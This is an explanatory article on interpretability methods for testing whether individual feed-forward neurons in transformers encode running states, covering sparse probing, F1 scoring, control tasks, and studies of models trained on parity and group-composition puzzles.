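# Probing feed-forward neurons for the intermediate states a language model tracks

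## What are feed-forward neurons, and what would it mean for a model to keep track of a state?

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. People often want such a model to keep track of something as it changes, such as the positions of chess pieces over twenty moves or the value of a variable over several lines of code. *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (2024) informally defines this task, called state tracking, as working out the state of a world from a text that lists updates to it in order. Models are still unreliable at this when the list is long. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) tested a range of Gemini, Claude and GPT models. They handled the simpler kinds of update well, but on the harder kinds their accuracy fell as the sequences grew, nearly to zero on the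 hardest problems.

A model that answers correctly may have computed the current state along the way, or it may have reached the answer without computing the intermediate states. To find out which, researchers look at the model's activations, the numbers it computes between input and output. They can examine a whole layer at once, or check whether any single neuron in the feed-forward layers has an activation that varies with the state.

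### The feed-forward layer as a sum over neurons

Most language models are transformers, which keep a vector (a list of numbers) for each token position. The vector starts as an encoding of the token, and a stack of blocks then adds to it one after another. The running sum at a position is called the residual stream. Each block has an attention layer, which brings in information from earlier positions, followed by a feed-forward layer, or MLP, which processes each position separately. After the last block, the model converts the vector at the final position into probabilities for the next token.

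Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, studied a 16-layer model whose residual stream has 1,024 dimensions. Each feed-forward layer expands the vector to 4,096 numbers, which are the activations of the layer's neurons, and then compresses it back to 1,024. The model has 65,536 of these neurons in total.

Each neuron has a vector of input weights, k, and a vector of output weights, v. When a vector x arrives, the layer takes the dot product of x and k, which is large when the two point in similar directions. It passes the result through a nonlinear function f, for instance ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. What comes out is the neuron's activation, m. The layer then multiplies v by m and adds the product to its output. Leaving aside constant terms, the whole layer with n neurons is

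FF(x) = m₁v₁ + m₂v₂ + … + mₙvₙ, where mᵢ = f(x · kᵢ)

and the residual stream after the layer is its old value plus FF(x). The vector vᵢ is the neuron's value vector: the direction in which the neuron pushes the residual stream when it is active. Because the output is a plain sum, anyone can separate out exactly what one neuron contributed to it, whether or not that contribution means anything.

*Prox* (2026), a study of how to speed up these layers, reports that the most widely adopted design is now SwiGLU, which Qwen3, Llama-3 and Mistral all use. A SwiGLU neuron has two input vectors. It takes the dot product of each with the layer's input, applies a smooth threshold to one of the results, and multiplies the two to get its activation, m. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (2025) explains that each neuron still has a single value vector,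 so the formula above still applies with this new m. However, m can now be strongly negative, in which case the neuron subtracts a multiple of its value vector from the layer's output. A test that checks only for high activation can miss this.

### Why neurons have a better claim than coordinates

Some papers use "neuron" for a single coordinate of the residual stream or of a layer's output. These hidden-vector dimensions differ from feed-forward neurons, and there is a mathematical reason to expect each one to be less informative.

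*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) explains the reason in terms of rotation. If we rotate all the vectors in the residual stream and adjust the weights that read from it and write to it to match, every dot product stays the same, and so does the model's behaviour, but each coordinate holds a different number. In this idealised picture, nothing in the architecture makes a single coordinate more likely to have its own meaning than a random mixture of all the coordinates.

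The argument doesn't apply to feed-forward neurons because f acts on each of them separately. If two neurons have the values 1 and −1 just before a ReLU, the ReLU turns them into 1 and 0. If we first rotate the pair by 45 degrees, it becomes about 1.41 and 0, which the ReLU doesn't change, and rotating back gives 1 and −1. The results differ, so the rotation changes what the layer computes. Researchers say that such neurons form a privileged basis. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) concludes only that single neurons are "more likely to be independently meaningful", and training can still produce superposition, in which a model spreads each feature over several neurons.

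The coordinates of the residual stream are not quite arbitrary either. *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) matched each coordinate in one model with its best-correlated coordinate in another, then repeated the matching after rotating the vectors at random. Across 12 pairs of models, the average correlation was 0.27 before the rotation and 0.25 after it. The difference was small, but it was in the same direction in every pair. The original coordinates also matched much less well than those given by the best rotation the researchers found. The original coordinates may have their slight advantage over random ones because some operations in a transformer act on each coordinate separately, as does Adam, a common training algorithm. The contrast between neurons and hidden-vector dimensions is therefore one of degree.

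### Keys and values

The idea that a single neuron might represent something recognisable owes much to Geva and colleagues, who interpreted the formula above as a memory. In this interpretation, kᵢ is a key that matches some pattern in the text so far, and vᵢ is the value the layer retrieves when the key matches.

They tested the keys by sampling 160 neurons and finding, for each, the 25 sentence openings in the training data that activated it most. Graduate students then looked for patterns in these openings and found at least one for every neuron, and 3.6 on average. One neuron responded to text about television shows, another to openings that ended in the word "substitutes". But a pattern had to appear in only three of the 25 openings to count, and the students saw only the strongest activations, so the result falls well short of showing what each neuron means.

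The researchers multiplied each value vector by the matrix that the model uses to turn its final vector into token scores. This projection, often called the logit lens, ranks the vocabulary by how much the neuron promotes each token. For up to 3.5% of neurons in the upper layers, the top-ranked token was the next word in the example that activated the neuron most strongly, compared with 0.0004% by chance. In the lower ten layers, this share was close to zero.

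A follow-up, *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space* (Geva, Caciularu and colleagues, 2022), looked for concepts, whereas the earlier study had looked for exact next words. Annotators inspected the 30 tokens that each sampled value vector promoted most. In the 16-layer model, 55.1% of those tokens fitted some concept, compared with 22.7% for random vectors. In GPT-2, an early model from OpenAI, the figures were 37% and 16%. One GPT-2 neuron promoted "drinks", "coffee", "tea" and "soda". The comparison with random vectors matters because people evidently find themes in a fair number of random word lists too.

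On this reading, a state neuron's key would match whatever in the residual stream marks a given state, and its value would promote the token that names that state. But the patterns in these studies were words, phrases and topics, most of which a reader can spot without working through a sequence of updates. A single neuron also seldom determines a layer's output. In the 2020 experiments, a typical input activated hundreds of neurons per layer, and in at least 68% of cases the token the layer promoted most was not the top token of any of its neurons.

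### What a state is

A state is the information about the past needed to work out the next step. The standard way to make this exact is the finite automaton. *Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2025) defines one as an alphabet of inputs, a finite set of states, a starting state, and a transition rule that takes the current state and the next input and returns the new state.

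Parity is about the smallest interesting case. The inputs are 0 and 1. The state is "even" or "odd", depending on the number of 1s so far, and it starts as "even". A 1 flips the state and a 0 leaves it unchanged. For the input 1, 0, 1, 1 the automaton runs as follows.

| Position | Input | State before | State after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | even | odd |
| 2 | 0 | odd | odd |
| 3 | 1 | odd | even |
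| 4 | 1 | even | odd |

Someone at position 4 who knows that the state so far is "even" needs to know nothing else about the first three inputs. The current input alone does not determine the state. Positions 3 and 4 have the same input but end in different states, and positions 1 and 2 end in the same state despite having different inputs. A neuron that only detects the symbol 1 would agree with "odd" at two of the four positions, which is no better than chance.

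Parity has only two possible states, but it is relatively hard to track because the result depends on every input. When a program overwrites a variable, a model can ignore the earlier values, but when the program adds to a variable, the new value depends on the old one. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* sorts problems into four levels and places parity on the third, above overwriting, because of this dependence. The fourth level includes tracking the order of five shuffled objects, which has 120 possibilities.

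### Recomputing a state and holding one

A feed-forward neuron has no memory. The layer computes the neuron's activation from the vector at the current position and fixed weights, without using the neuron's activation at the previous position. If a neuron is active for "odd" at both position 1 and position 2 of the example, the layer has computed that activation separately at each position.

Any information a transformer carries forward travels through the residual stream, which takes it up through the layers at one position, or through attention, which fetches it from earlier positions. *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu, 2026) explains that activation flows only from lower layers to higher ones. If a model builds each state from the previous one, each new state has to sit in a higher layer than the last, and a long enough sequence uses up all the layers.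 Writing the state out as a token avoids this problem because the token comes back in at the bottom layer. Models do this in a chain of thought, the intermediate steps they write before an answer. In the parity example, the model would write "odd", "odd", "even", "odd", and at each step it would need only the last word written and the next input.

Recurrent networks, an older family of models, by contrast pass a set of internal values directly from one word to the next, so a single unit can retain information across words. In *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019) found units that do this in an LSTM, a recurrent network with gates that control what each unit keeps. The network had 1,300 units in two layers. It had to choose the right verb form in sentences such as "the boys near the car greet the guy", which requires retaining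 the plural number of "boys" past the singular noun "car".

The researchers ablated the units one at a time, fixing each unit's activation at zero. Two had unusually large effects, one only on plural subjects and the other only on singular subjects. Ablating unit 776 reduced accuracy on plural subjects followed by a singular noun from 92.0% to 48.0%, about what guessing would give. Ablating unit 988 reduced accuracy on singular subjects followed by a plural noun from 87.2% to 54.2%.

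At every word, a unit's new value is its old value times a "forget" gate, plus a candidate value times an "input" gate. Between subject and verb, the forget gates of units 776 and 988 stayed near one and their input gates near zero, so the units kept the subject's grammatical number despite the noun in between. A third unit, 1150, was active only during that stretch of the sentence, and its exceptionally strong connections to those gates pushed the forget gates toward one and the input gates toward zero.

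However, removing either of the two units did little harm when the subject and verb were close together. With both units excluded, a linear classifier could still recover the subject's number from the rest of the network for a few words. This more distributed code then represented the intervening noun's number instead.

### Decoded, used, carried

"The model tracks the state" can mean three things. It can mean that the state is decodable, so someone can tell what it is from a neuron's activation. It can mean that the model uses the neuron, so changing the activation changes the model's later output. Or it can mean that at each step the model works out the new state from the one before.

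There is evidence of all three for the LSTM's number units. The subject's number could be read from them across the sentence, accuracy collapsed without them, and the gates show that the value was kept from word to word. In a transformer, one of the three can much more easily be true without the others.

A probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's activations. It shows only what information can be decoded from them. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) make this point about their own probes in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, adding that it takes an intervention to find out whether the model relies on that information. For example, a neuron might track parity perfectly while later layers ignore the direction it writes to.

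Even if a model uses a neuron that matches the state, it may not be carrying that state from one step to the next. Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022) prove in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* that a single transformer layer can compute parity, which is whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even. Attention adds up the 1s so far at every position in parallel, and the feed-forward layer works out whether each total is odd. For 1, 0, 1, 1 the totals are 1, 1, 2 and 3, which give "odd", "odd", "even", "odd". A neuron in that layer could match the state at all four positions, and the answer could depend on it entirely, without the model using the "even" at position 3 to compute the "odd" at position 4. Trained models seem to favour parallel methods like this. Li and colleagues trained models to compose shuffles and found mechanisms that combine groups of moves in parallel, but no evidence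 of step-by-step simulation.

When a model writes out its intermediate states in a chain of thought, the written tokens carry the state from one step to the next, and a feed-forward neuron can at most help compute the next token. To show that the state is carried, a researcher then has to show that the model depends on the states it has written, rather than recomputing each one from the inputs.

Probing single neurons gives more detail about which unit responds, to which state, and at which position. A probe that uses a whole hidden vector may recover parity from a layer without showing where in the layer it is encoded. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) uses sparse probes, which are limited to a handful of neurons or just one. These probes identify particular units, whose input and output weights a researcher can then inspect. When there are more than two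 states, the same kind of test can distinguish a neuron that responds to one state from a neuron that responds to several. A neuron's activation is computed anew at each position, so a neuron that reliably matches "odd" at position 4 may fail to at position 40, and accuracy averaged over all positions would hide the failure.

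## How is a single neuron tested for a state?

To look for a neuron that matches parity, a researcher gives the model many strings of 0s and 1s and compares each neuron's activation at every position with the correct state there. The procedure, which Gurnee and colleagues set out in 2023 as sparse probing, has five steps:

1. Label every token position with the true state.
2. Record each neuron's activation at those positions.
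3. Score each neuron by how well its activation separates the states.
4. Fit a simple classifier to the k best neurons, where k can be one.
5. Measure the classifier on data that played no part in steps 3 and 4.

### Labels and activations

The labels come from running the automaton on the input. In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang (2026) labels each position in a binary string with the parity so far, and each position in a series of shuffles with the current order of three objects, which has six possible values. Jiang's probes read the residual stream, but the same labels would work for neurons.

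When there are more than two states, researchers usually ask a separate yes-or-no question about each one. Five shuffled objects have 120 possible orders, so the answer to each question would be "yes" at fewer than 1% of positions. It may then be more practical to ask about part of the state, such as which object is first.

Gurnee and colleagues measure activations after the nonlinearity because everything from there to the residual stream is linear, so later layers can also read a weighted sum of these activations. Where activations are measured matters a lot in practice. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, looked for the smallest set of units that could reproduce how Llama 3.1 8B matches verbs to subjects. The sets were about 100 times smaller with neurons as the units than with coordinates of the feed-forward layer's output.

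Researchers often test a neuron for a property of a whole passage, such as its language, by averaging the neuron's activation over the passage. This doesn't work for a state that changes from token to token, because the average combines activations from different states.

### Scoring the neurons

The simplest score is the difference of class means, which is a neuron's average activation at "odd" positions minus its average at "even" positions. For more than two states, Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, add up the absolute differences between every pair of averages. This score is quick to compute, but it tends to be higher for neurons with generally large activations unless the researcher rescales the activations first.

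It also misses any neuron whose average activation is the same in both states. Suppose a SwiGLU neuron has an activation of 2 at half of the "odd" positions, −2 at the other half, and 0 at every "even" position. Both averages are zero, although the neuron separates the states perfectly. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) treats a neuron's positive and negative activations as two separate units, which would solve this problem.

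Mutual information is a more general score because it measures how much knowing the activation reduces uncertainty about the state, whatever the shape of the relationship. It would therefore pick out the SwiGLU neuron. But a linear classifier on one neuron can only set a single threshold and label one side of it "odd", so it would still get half of the "odd" positions wrong.

Both scores rate neurons one at a time, so they can miss a neuron that is useful only in combination with others. Suppose neuron A's activation is c + 1 for "odd" and c for "even", where c is unrelated to parity, and neuron B's activation is c. B alone carries no information about parity, but subtracting B from A gives 1 for "odd" and 0 for "even".

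An L1-penalised probe can find such a pair. It fits one classifier to all the neurons with a penalty on the absolute size of the weights, which pushes most of them to zero, and then ranks the neurons by weight. When two neurons carry the same information, the probe may keep one and drop the other, so a weight of zero doesn't show that a neuron is uninformative. *Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models* (Durrani, Sajjad and colleagues, 2020) adds a penalty on the squared weights, which encourages related units to share the weight. The "neurons" in that paper are dimensions of the hidden vector.

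Gurnee and colleagues propose two further methods. Adaptive thresholding fits a probe to many neurons, keeps those with the largest weights, refits the probe to them, and repeats this until only k are left. A neuron that drops out early cannot come back. Optimal sparse probing looks for the provably best set of k neurons. There are more than two quadrillion ways to choose five neurons from a layer of 3,072, so the method uses an algorithm that can rule out most sets without trying them.

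The guarantee covers only the neurons the algorithm is given and the loss it minimises. To save time, the researchers gave it the 50 neurons with the largest difference of means, which would probably have excluded Neuron B, and stopped it after a minute, often before it had finished.

The researchers compared most of these methods across their models and features using F1 scores, which range from 0 to 1 and are explained below.

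| Method | F1, one neuron | F1, eight neurons | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons chosen at random | 0.573 | 0.755 | 0.3 |
| Difference of means | 0.832 | 0.890 | 0.3 |
| Mutual information | 0.831 | 0.886 | 32.2 |
| L1-penalised probe | 0.818 | 0.906 | 7.8 |
| Optimal sparse probing | 0.831 | 0.902 | 53.0 |

For a single neuron, the crudest score did as well as the slowest. The methods that consider neurons jointly did slightly better than the others when eight neurons were used. Each figure comes from whichever layer scored best, which makes all the results look slightly better than they are. The figures also depend on both the classifier and the ranking, which Antverg and Belinkov argue researchers should evaluate separately.

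### Precision, recall and F1

Accuracy is a poor measure when a state is rare. If there are six equally common orders of three objects and the question is whether the current order is ABC, a classifier that always answers "no" is right five times out of six. Gurnee and colleagues therefore use precision, the share of "yes" answers that are correct, and recall, the share of true cases that get a "yes". F1 combines them:

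F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose the test data has 600 positions, 100 for each order. One neuron is active at every ABC and ACB position and nowhere else. For ABC, its recall is 1, its precision is 0.5 and its F1 is 0.67. It seems to match a broader feature, "A is in first place". Another neuron is active only at the 50 ABC positions that follow a particular swap. Its precision is 1 and its recall is 0.5, so its F1 is also 0.67, but it matches a narrower feature.

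High recall with low precision can also mean that the neuron is polysemantic. The false positives help distinguish these cases. Here they all had A in first place, whereas a polysemantic neuron's false positives would have no obvious connection to each other.

Gurnee and colleagues found real neurons of both the broad and the narrow kind in their largest model. They looked for passive verbs and found a neuron that was active on all of them, but also on neighbouring prepositions and some past participles. Another neuron was active on most verbs, especially infinitives, but not on passive ones. Neither neuron exactly matches a grammatical category, and a model's features may not match a researcher's list of states either.

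An F1 score also has to be compared with the score of a trivial rule. For parity, always answering "odd" gives a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1, so a neuron with an F1 of 0.67 does no better than that rule. For one order out of six, always answering "yes" gives an F1 of only 0.29.

### Choosing the negative examples

The neurons a probe finds depend on the negative examples it is given. Gurnee and colleagues use the example of searching for a neuron that represents politicians. A neuron that responds to any person's name will score well if the negative examples are random words, while one that responds to anything political will score well if they are the names of other people.

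The same problem arises with states. If no string in a parity dataset has more than two 1s, a neuron that is active when there has been exactly one 1 would match "odd" perfectly. The dataset would need strings with three or more 1s to show that the neuron doesn't track parity. The negatives should also include positions where the current input is 1 but the state is "even", because otherwise a neuron that only detects 1s could pass.

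A model may be able to compute a label without tracking a running state, even when the label seems to require one. Jiang points out that the nesting depth of a bracket sequence is the number of opening brackets minus the number of closing ones. A model could calculate that from the two totals without following the brackets in order.

### The best of 36,864 noise neurons

GPT-2 small has 36,864 neurons, 3,072 in each of its 12 layers. With this many, some neuron will appear to match almost any label by chance.

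To see how good the luckiest match would be, suppose that every neuron is independent noise. Over n examples, a neuron's correlation with the label is then roughly normally distributed around zero, with a standard deviation of 1/√n. The probability of a value more than t standard deviations above zero falls roughly as e^(−t²/2). Among N neurons, about N × e^(−t²/2) will exceed t, and this number reaches one when t = √(2 ln N). The best correlation is therefore about

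√(2 ln N / n)

For N = 36,864, ln N is about 10.5, and the best correlation with 100 examples is about 0.46. If "odd" and "even" are equally common, a noise neuron with that correlation would classify about 70 of the 100 examples correctly. With 10,000 examples, the best correlation is only 0.046. (The formula runs slightly high, but not by enough to matter here.)

A larger model makes this only a little worse, because N is inside a logarithm. With the 524,288 neurons of the largest model Gurnee and colleagues studied, the figure for 100 examples rises from 0.46 to 0.51. The number of independent examples matters much more. If a variable keeps its value for 50 tokens at a time, 10,000 token positions contain far fewer than 10,000 independent examples.

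A researcher can detect a lucky match by testing the neuron on held-out data. On 100 new examples, the winning noise neuron's correlation is again a random draw centred on zero, so it will probably be far from 0.46. This works only if the researcher didn't use the held-out data to choose the neuron. If they choose the neuron using all the data and only then split the data to train and test the classifier, the chance correlation will also be present in the test data.

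*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) avoids this in cross-validation, where each part of the training data takes a turn as the test set, by repeating the selection from scratch each time. For state tracking, it also makes sense to hold out whole sequences, since neighbouring positions in one sequence share most of their history.

### Control tasks and selectivity

Testing on held-out data doesn't rule out that a neuron is responding to something merely correlated with the state. For example, if "odd" is more common at early positions in both the training and test data, a neuron that responds to early positions will do well on both.

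Hewitt and Liang (2019) addressed a similar problem in grammar in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. A probe that labels words as nouns, verbs and so on might simply learn which words usually get which label. To measure how well a probe could do this, they gave each distinct word a random label from the same set of 45 and used that label wherever the word appeared. A probe can learn this control task only by memorising the labels. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

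On ELMo, an early language model, a linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. The two probes were almost equally accurate on the real task, but the more flexible one could have got much of its score by memorising words.

Limiting a probe to fewer units also limits how much it can memorise. Durrani and colleagues found that a probe using 400 of the 9,984 hidden-vector dimensions in BERT, another early model, labelled parts of speech with 95.86% accuracy, compared with 96.04% using all of them. Using only those 400 raised selectivity from 14.45 to 31.68.

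A probe on one neuron has just a weight and a threshold, so it can hardly memorise anything. But a search through tens of thousands of neurons can find one that fits the labels by chance. A fair control therefore has to repeat the whole search with random labels, not just refit the probe on the chosen neuron.

Hewitt and Liang's control doesn't transfer directly to parity, where there are only two input symbols. If the random labels for 0 and 1 differ, any neuron that detects 1s will score perfectly on the control. That score is little evidence about parity, so the control has to target whatever shortcut is available.

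*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses controls to check whether its probes rely only on position. The probes predict success or failure from whole hidden vectors. One control assigns the same random label to every example at a given position. Another shuffles the real labels among the examples at each position, which keeps the proportion of each label there but breaks the link between labels and individual examples. All 50 main probes did better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones, so they must have used information other than position.

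For parity, a researcher could similarly swap entire label sequences between strings of the same length. This preserves how the labels vary with position and from one step to the next, but each string now has labels computed from a different string.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticizes selectivity, arguing that word-level control tasks are unlike real language because they give each word only one label, while many real words have more than one part of speech. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on a control task dropped substantially when the researchers replaced the trained model with a random one. Control accuracy therefore depends on the model's activations as well as the probe, so selectivity does not measure the probe alone.

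### What Gurnee and colleagues found

Gurnee and colleagues tested over 100 yes-or-no features in seven Pythia models, an open family from the research group EleutherAI. The models range from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The features included the language of a passage, parts of speech, programming languages and facts about people named in the text.

None of the features involved following a list of updates. The closest were features of LaTeX, the markup language for mathematical papers. Whether a token is inside a formula depends on which opening and closing markers came before it, and the researchers used a small finite-state machine to help produce the labels.

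One set of experiments used 21 compound words such as "social security". For each compound, the researchers collected 2,000 short texts ending in it, 4,000 in which only the first word matched and 4,000 in which only the last word did. Many individual neurons separated the texts ending in the compound from the other texts almost perfectly.

On a much larger body of text, the same neurons were active on a huge variety of unrelated phrases. One neuron in the smallest model responded to "prime factors", part of "International Covenant", and many other phrases. The negative examples had ruled out responses to either half of the compound alone, but not to unrelated text.

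Even so, the model may be able to identify the compound. The researchers found three neurons in one layer that were all active for "social security" but otherwise mostly responded to different phrases. Adding their activations separated the compound almost perfectly from every other token combination observed. The researchers took this as an example of superposition in a real language model and found signs in the weights that superposition was most common in the early layers.

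Neurons for the general context of a passage seemed much more selective. The researchers found neurons that were active on French text and almost nowhere else, and others for the programming language Go or for US patent documents. To see whether the models used these neurons, they ablated them one at a time and recorded the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token. Ablating one French neuron raised the loss on French text by 8% in the smallest model but by only 0.2% in the largest.

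No small set of neurons could tell true factual statements from false ones, and the probe needed about 1,024 neurons to reach 90% accuracy. Other neurons matched people's gender or occupation, but ablating them one at a time barely affected how well the model answered questions about those facts. The researchers suggest that the model may have computed the fact earlier, or that other neurons may serve as a backup.

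They warn that probing gives "limited insight into causation" and is easily misled by accidental patterns in the dataset. It also cannot detect a feature that the model builds up over several layers. When one neuron does poorly but several together do well, the cause may be superposition, or each neuron may match a more specific feature. For example, separate neurons for different sports can together identify athletes. Because a sparse probe is meant to find the smallest useful set of neurons, it can leave out others that duplicate the ones chosen. To find those, a researcher has to remove the chosen neurons and search again.

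The researchers also stress how hard it is to prove that a neuron responds to only one thing. Their French neuron was active on French names in English text, and an unrelated feature that appears once in a billion tokens would be easy to miss. Another neuron separated paper titles from other text with an F1 above 0.95, but titles accounted for less than half of its activations. Most of the rest were section headings, which were too rare in the random negative examples to affect the score.

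### Later uses of the method

Many later papers use sparse probing to evaluate sparse autoencoders (SAEs), separately trained networks that re-express a model's activations as a larger set of rarely active features. The idea is that a good SAE should concentrate a concept in a few features, so a probe on those features should do well. *AdaptiveK* (2025), for example, uses 35 yes-or-no tasks, selects one to five features for each task by their difference of means, and tests on 1,000 held-out examples.

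Shabalin and Piotrowski made a similar comparison for transcoders, which approximate a feed-forward layer using a larger set of rarely active features. On a benchmark of 113 tasks, ordinary neurons did at least as well as the transcoder in all eight cases. The transcoders did better at detecting specific two-word phrases, so they extended the test to 1,500 such phrases. The best neurons still had an average AUC of 0.988, which means a neuron was more active on a text with the phrase than on one without it about 99% of the time.

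They then looked at the text that activated each chosen unit most strongly. This text contained the right phrase in 75.6% of cases for the transcoder features and in almost none for the neurons. Researchers can check a candidate state neuron the same way, by running the model on ordinary text and looking at where the neuron is most active.

Arora and colleagues choose neurons without a probe. They rank them by attribution, an estimate of how much each neuron's activation contributes to a particular output. About 200 neurons were enough to reproduce almost all of Llama's preference for the correct verb form. Because this method selects neurons by their effect on the output, it could miss a neuron that matches the state perfectly but has no such effect.

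## What did neuron probing find in a transformer trained to track a known state?

Zhang and colleagues looked for neurons that matched a running state, whereas Gurnee and colleagues looked for neurons that matched properties of a text, such as its language. Zhang and colleagues trained transformers on puzzles with 60 possible states, had them write out the state after every update, and recorded which neurons were active for which state. They concluded that separate groups of neurons in the last few layers correspond to separate states, and that the model had learned the puzzle's finite automaton. There is good evidence that the neurons are linked to states, but the paper's main percentages come from a score that even an unselective neuron can pass.

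### The task

A dial with three positions, 0, 1 and 2, works as a small version of the puzzle. It starts at 0. Each input turns it forward by 0, 1 or 2 places, and after 2 it comes round to 0 again. The inputs 2, 2, 1 move the dial to 2, then to 1, then to 2. The model reads the inputs and a colon, then writes the states:

2 2 1 : 2 1 2

To write each new state, the model needs only the next input and the state before it. For the dial, these combine as follows.

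| | Previous state 0 | Previous state 1 | Previous state 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Input 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Input 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |

Each state appears once in every row and once in every column, so three of the nine pairs lead to each state.

Mathematicians call a system like this a group because its moves can be combined and every move can be undone. Zhang and colleagues used three groups with 60 elements each. Each group's table has 3,600 cells, 60 of which lead to any given state. Z₆₀ works like a dial with 60 positions. A₅ consists of the 60 ways to rearrange five objects with an even number of swaps. A₄ × Z₅ combines the 12 such rearrangements of four objects with a five-position dial.

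A model could solve Z₆₀ with the same kind of shortcut that works for parity, by adding up the inputs and taking the remainder after dividing by 60. In A₅, the order of the moves matters. Under a standard conjecture in complexity theory, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve A₅ for inputs of every length in a single pass.

The researchers first compared several kinds of one-layer model. The transformer that wrote out its states and an LSTM both learned all three groups at lengths up to 100. The researchers then split each group's elements into types and trained the models on sequences whose inputs were all of one type. The transformer still solved sequences that mixed the types, but the LSTM didn't. The researchers argue that a transformer relying on the inputs alone would have failed too, so it must also use the states it has written.

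The model still predicted the next state almost perfectly after any written state except the latest was changed, but changing the latest one reduced accuracy to 0.017. This is expected if the model applies the next input to whatever state comes last. Each row of the table contains each state only once, so a wrong previous state leads to a wrong next state.

In *Ceiling of a Task*, He, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on the same three groups. With the written states, the models solved every length tested, up to 128 inputs. When the researchers replaced those states with filler, random tokens or a fixed template, accuracy on A₅ fell to between 1.5% and 1.9%, close to the 1.7% expected from guessing.

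In these models, then, the written tokens carry the state from one step to the next, so the neurons only have to combine one input with one state that is already written. The models that Li, Guo and Andreas trained on shuffles had no written states to use.

### Which layers matter

Zhang and colleagues trained a 12-layer model with the GPT-2 small architecture on sequences of 2 to 20 inputs, and stopped when its accuracy on test data reached 99%. They number the layers from 0 to 11.

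They used activation patching to find the parts of the model that matter. They took one prompt whose next state was q and another whose next state was q′, then copied the output of a single feed-forward layer or attention head from the second run into the first. If P is a token's probability before the change and P* its probability afterwards, they measured the effect as

½ × [ (P*(q′) − P(q′)) / P(q′) + (P(q) − P*(q)) / P*(q) ]

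Suppose the patch raises the probability of q′ from 0.01 to 0.05 and lowers that of q from 0.9 to 0.3. The two terms are 4 and 2, so the effect is their average, 3. Because the measure uses relative changes, it can be large even when the model's answer stays the same. If the probability of q′ goes from one in a million to one in 100,000, the first term is 9, but the model is still very unlikely to write q′.

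On A₅, feed-forward layers had much larger effects than attention heads. Layer 0 mattered at the position of the current input, where it seems to strengthen the representation of that input. The late layers mattered at the final position, where the model predicts the next state. Some attention heads copy the input directly to the final position, while others copy it through the colon.

The model still needs attention to move the input to the final position, even though patching a single head has only a small effect. The effect could be small because several heads carry the input, so patching one leaves the others in place.

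The researchers then used the logit lens to measure how much each feed-forward layer raised the correct state's logit (its token's score before the model converts scores into probabilities). Most of the increase came from the last three layers, and layer 11 accounted for 72% of it on average. This method measures only what a layer adds directly to the output. If layer 11 needs something that layer 8 computes, the resulting increase is counted under layer 11.

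### Sorting neurons by state

The next state depends only on the current input and the previous state, so the researchers could record a neuron's activation for all 3,600 pairs and compare the result with the table. They then sorted the neurons with a procedure adapted from a study of how language models do arithmetic:

1. Work out which 60 pairs lead to each state.
2. Record the neuron's activation for all 3,600 pairs.
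3. Use the logit lens on the neuron's value vector to see how strongly it promotes each state's token. Fill a second grid with these logits, giving each pair the logit of the state it leads to.
4. Multiply the two grids cell by cell.
5. Take the 60 pairs with the highest products.
6. Compare them with the 60 pairs that lead to each state, and assign the neuron to a state if the F1 score is at least 0.2.

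Step 5 probably selects the 60 pairs by their products, because the pseudocode in an earlier version by Zhang and colleagues does so and step 4 would otherwise serve no purpose. The published paper's wording could also mean the 60 pairs with the highest activations.

Both sets contain 60 pairs, so precision and recall are equal, and F1 is the number of shared pairs divided by 60. Sixty pairs drawn at random would share one pair with a given state on average, which gives the researchers' chance value of 1/60, or 0.017. Their threshold of 0.2, or 12 shared pairs, is well above chance, but it still allows a neuron to be assigned to a state when 48 of its 60 pairs lead to other states, and a neuron could qualify for five states at once.

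The procedure assigned 90.0% of neurons to states in layer 11, 79.6% in layer 10 and 38.7% in layer 9. In layer 11, 15.5% of neurons (about 476 of 3,072) had a perfect F1 score, or about eight per state. The researchers conclude that several neurons together promote each state's token.

### Compression and distinction

A model can predict the next token almost perfectly without having learned the underlying states. Vafa, Chen and colleagues illustrate this in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024) with a version of Connect-4 in which players drop disks into seven columns until the board is full. On a board with 1,000 rows, a model that chooses columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of states, although it has no information about the board.

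They proposed two stricter tests based on the Myhill–Nerode theorem, a result about automata. Two sequences that lead to the same state allow exactly the same continuations, and any two different states differ in at least one continuation they allow. A compression test checks whether a model accepts the same continuations after two sequences that lead to the same state. A distinction test checks whether the model finds the continuations that separate two different states.

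Vafa and colleagues applied these tests to transformers trained on directions for taxi rides in Manhattan. In a model trained on random routes, a linear probe on the last layer recovered the current intersection 99% of the time and distinction was nearly perfect, but compression was only 0.50 on a scale from 0 to 1. In a model trained on shortest routes, the probe was 91% accurate and compression was 0.10. Both models often treated two routes to the same place as if they led to different places, even though the probe could usually recover the location.

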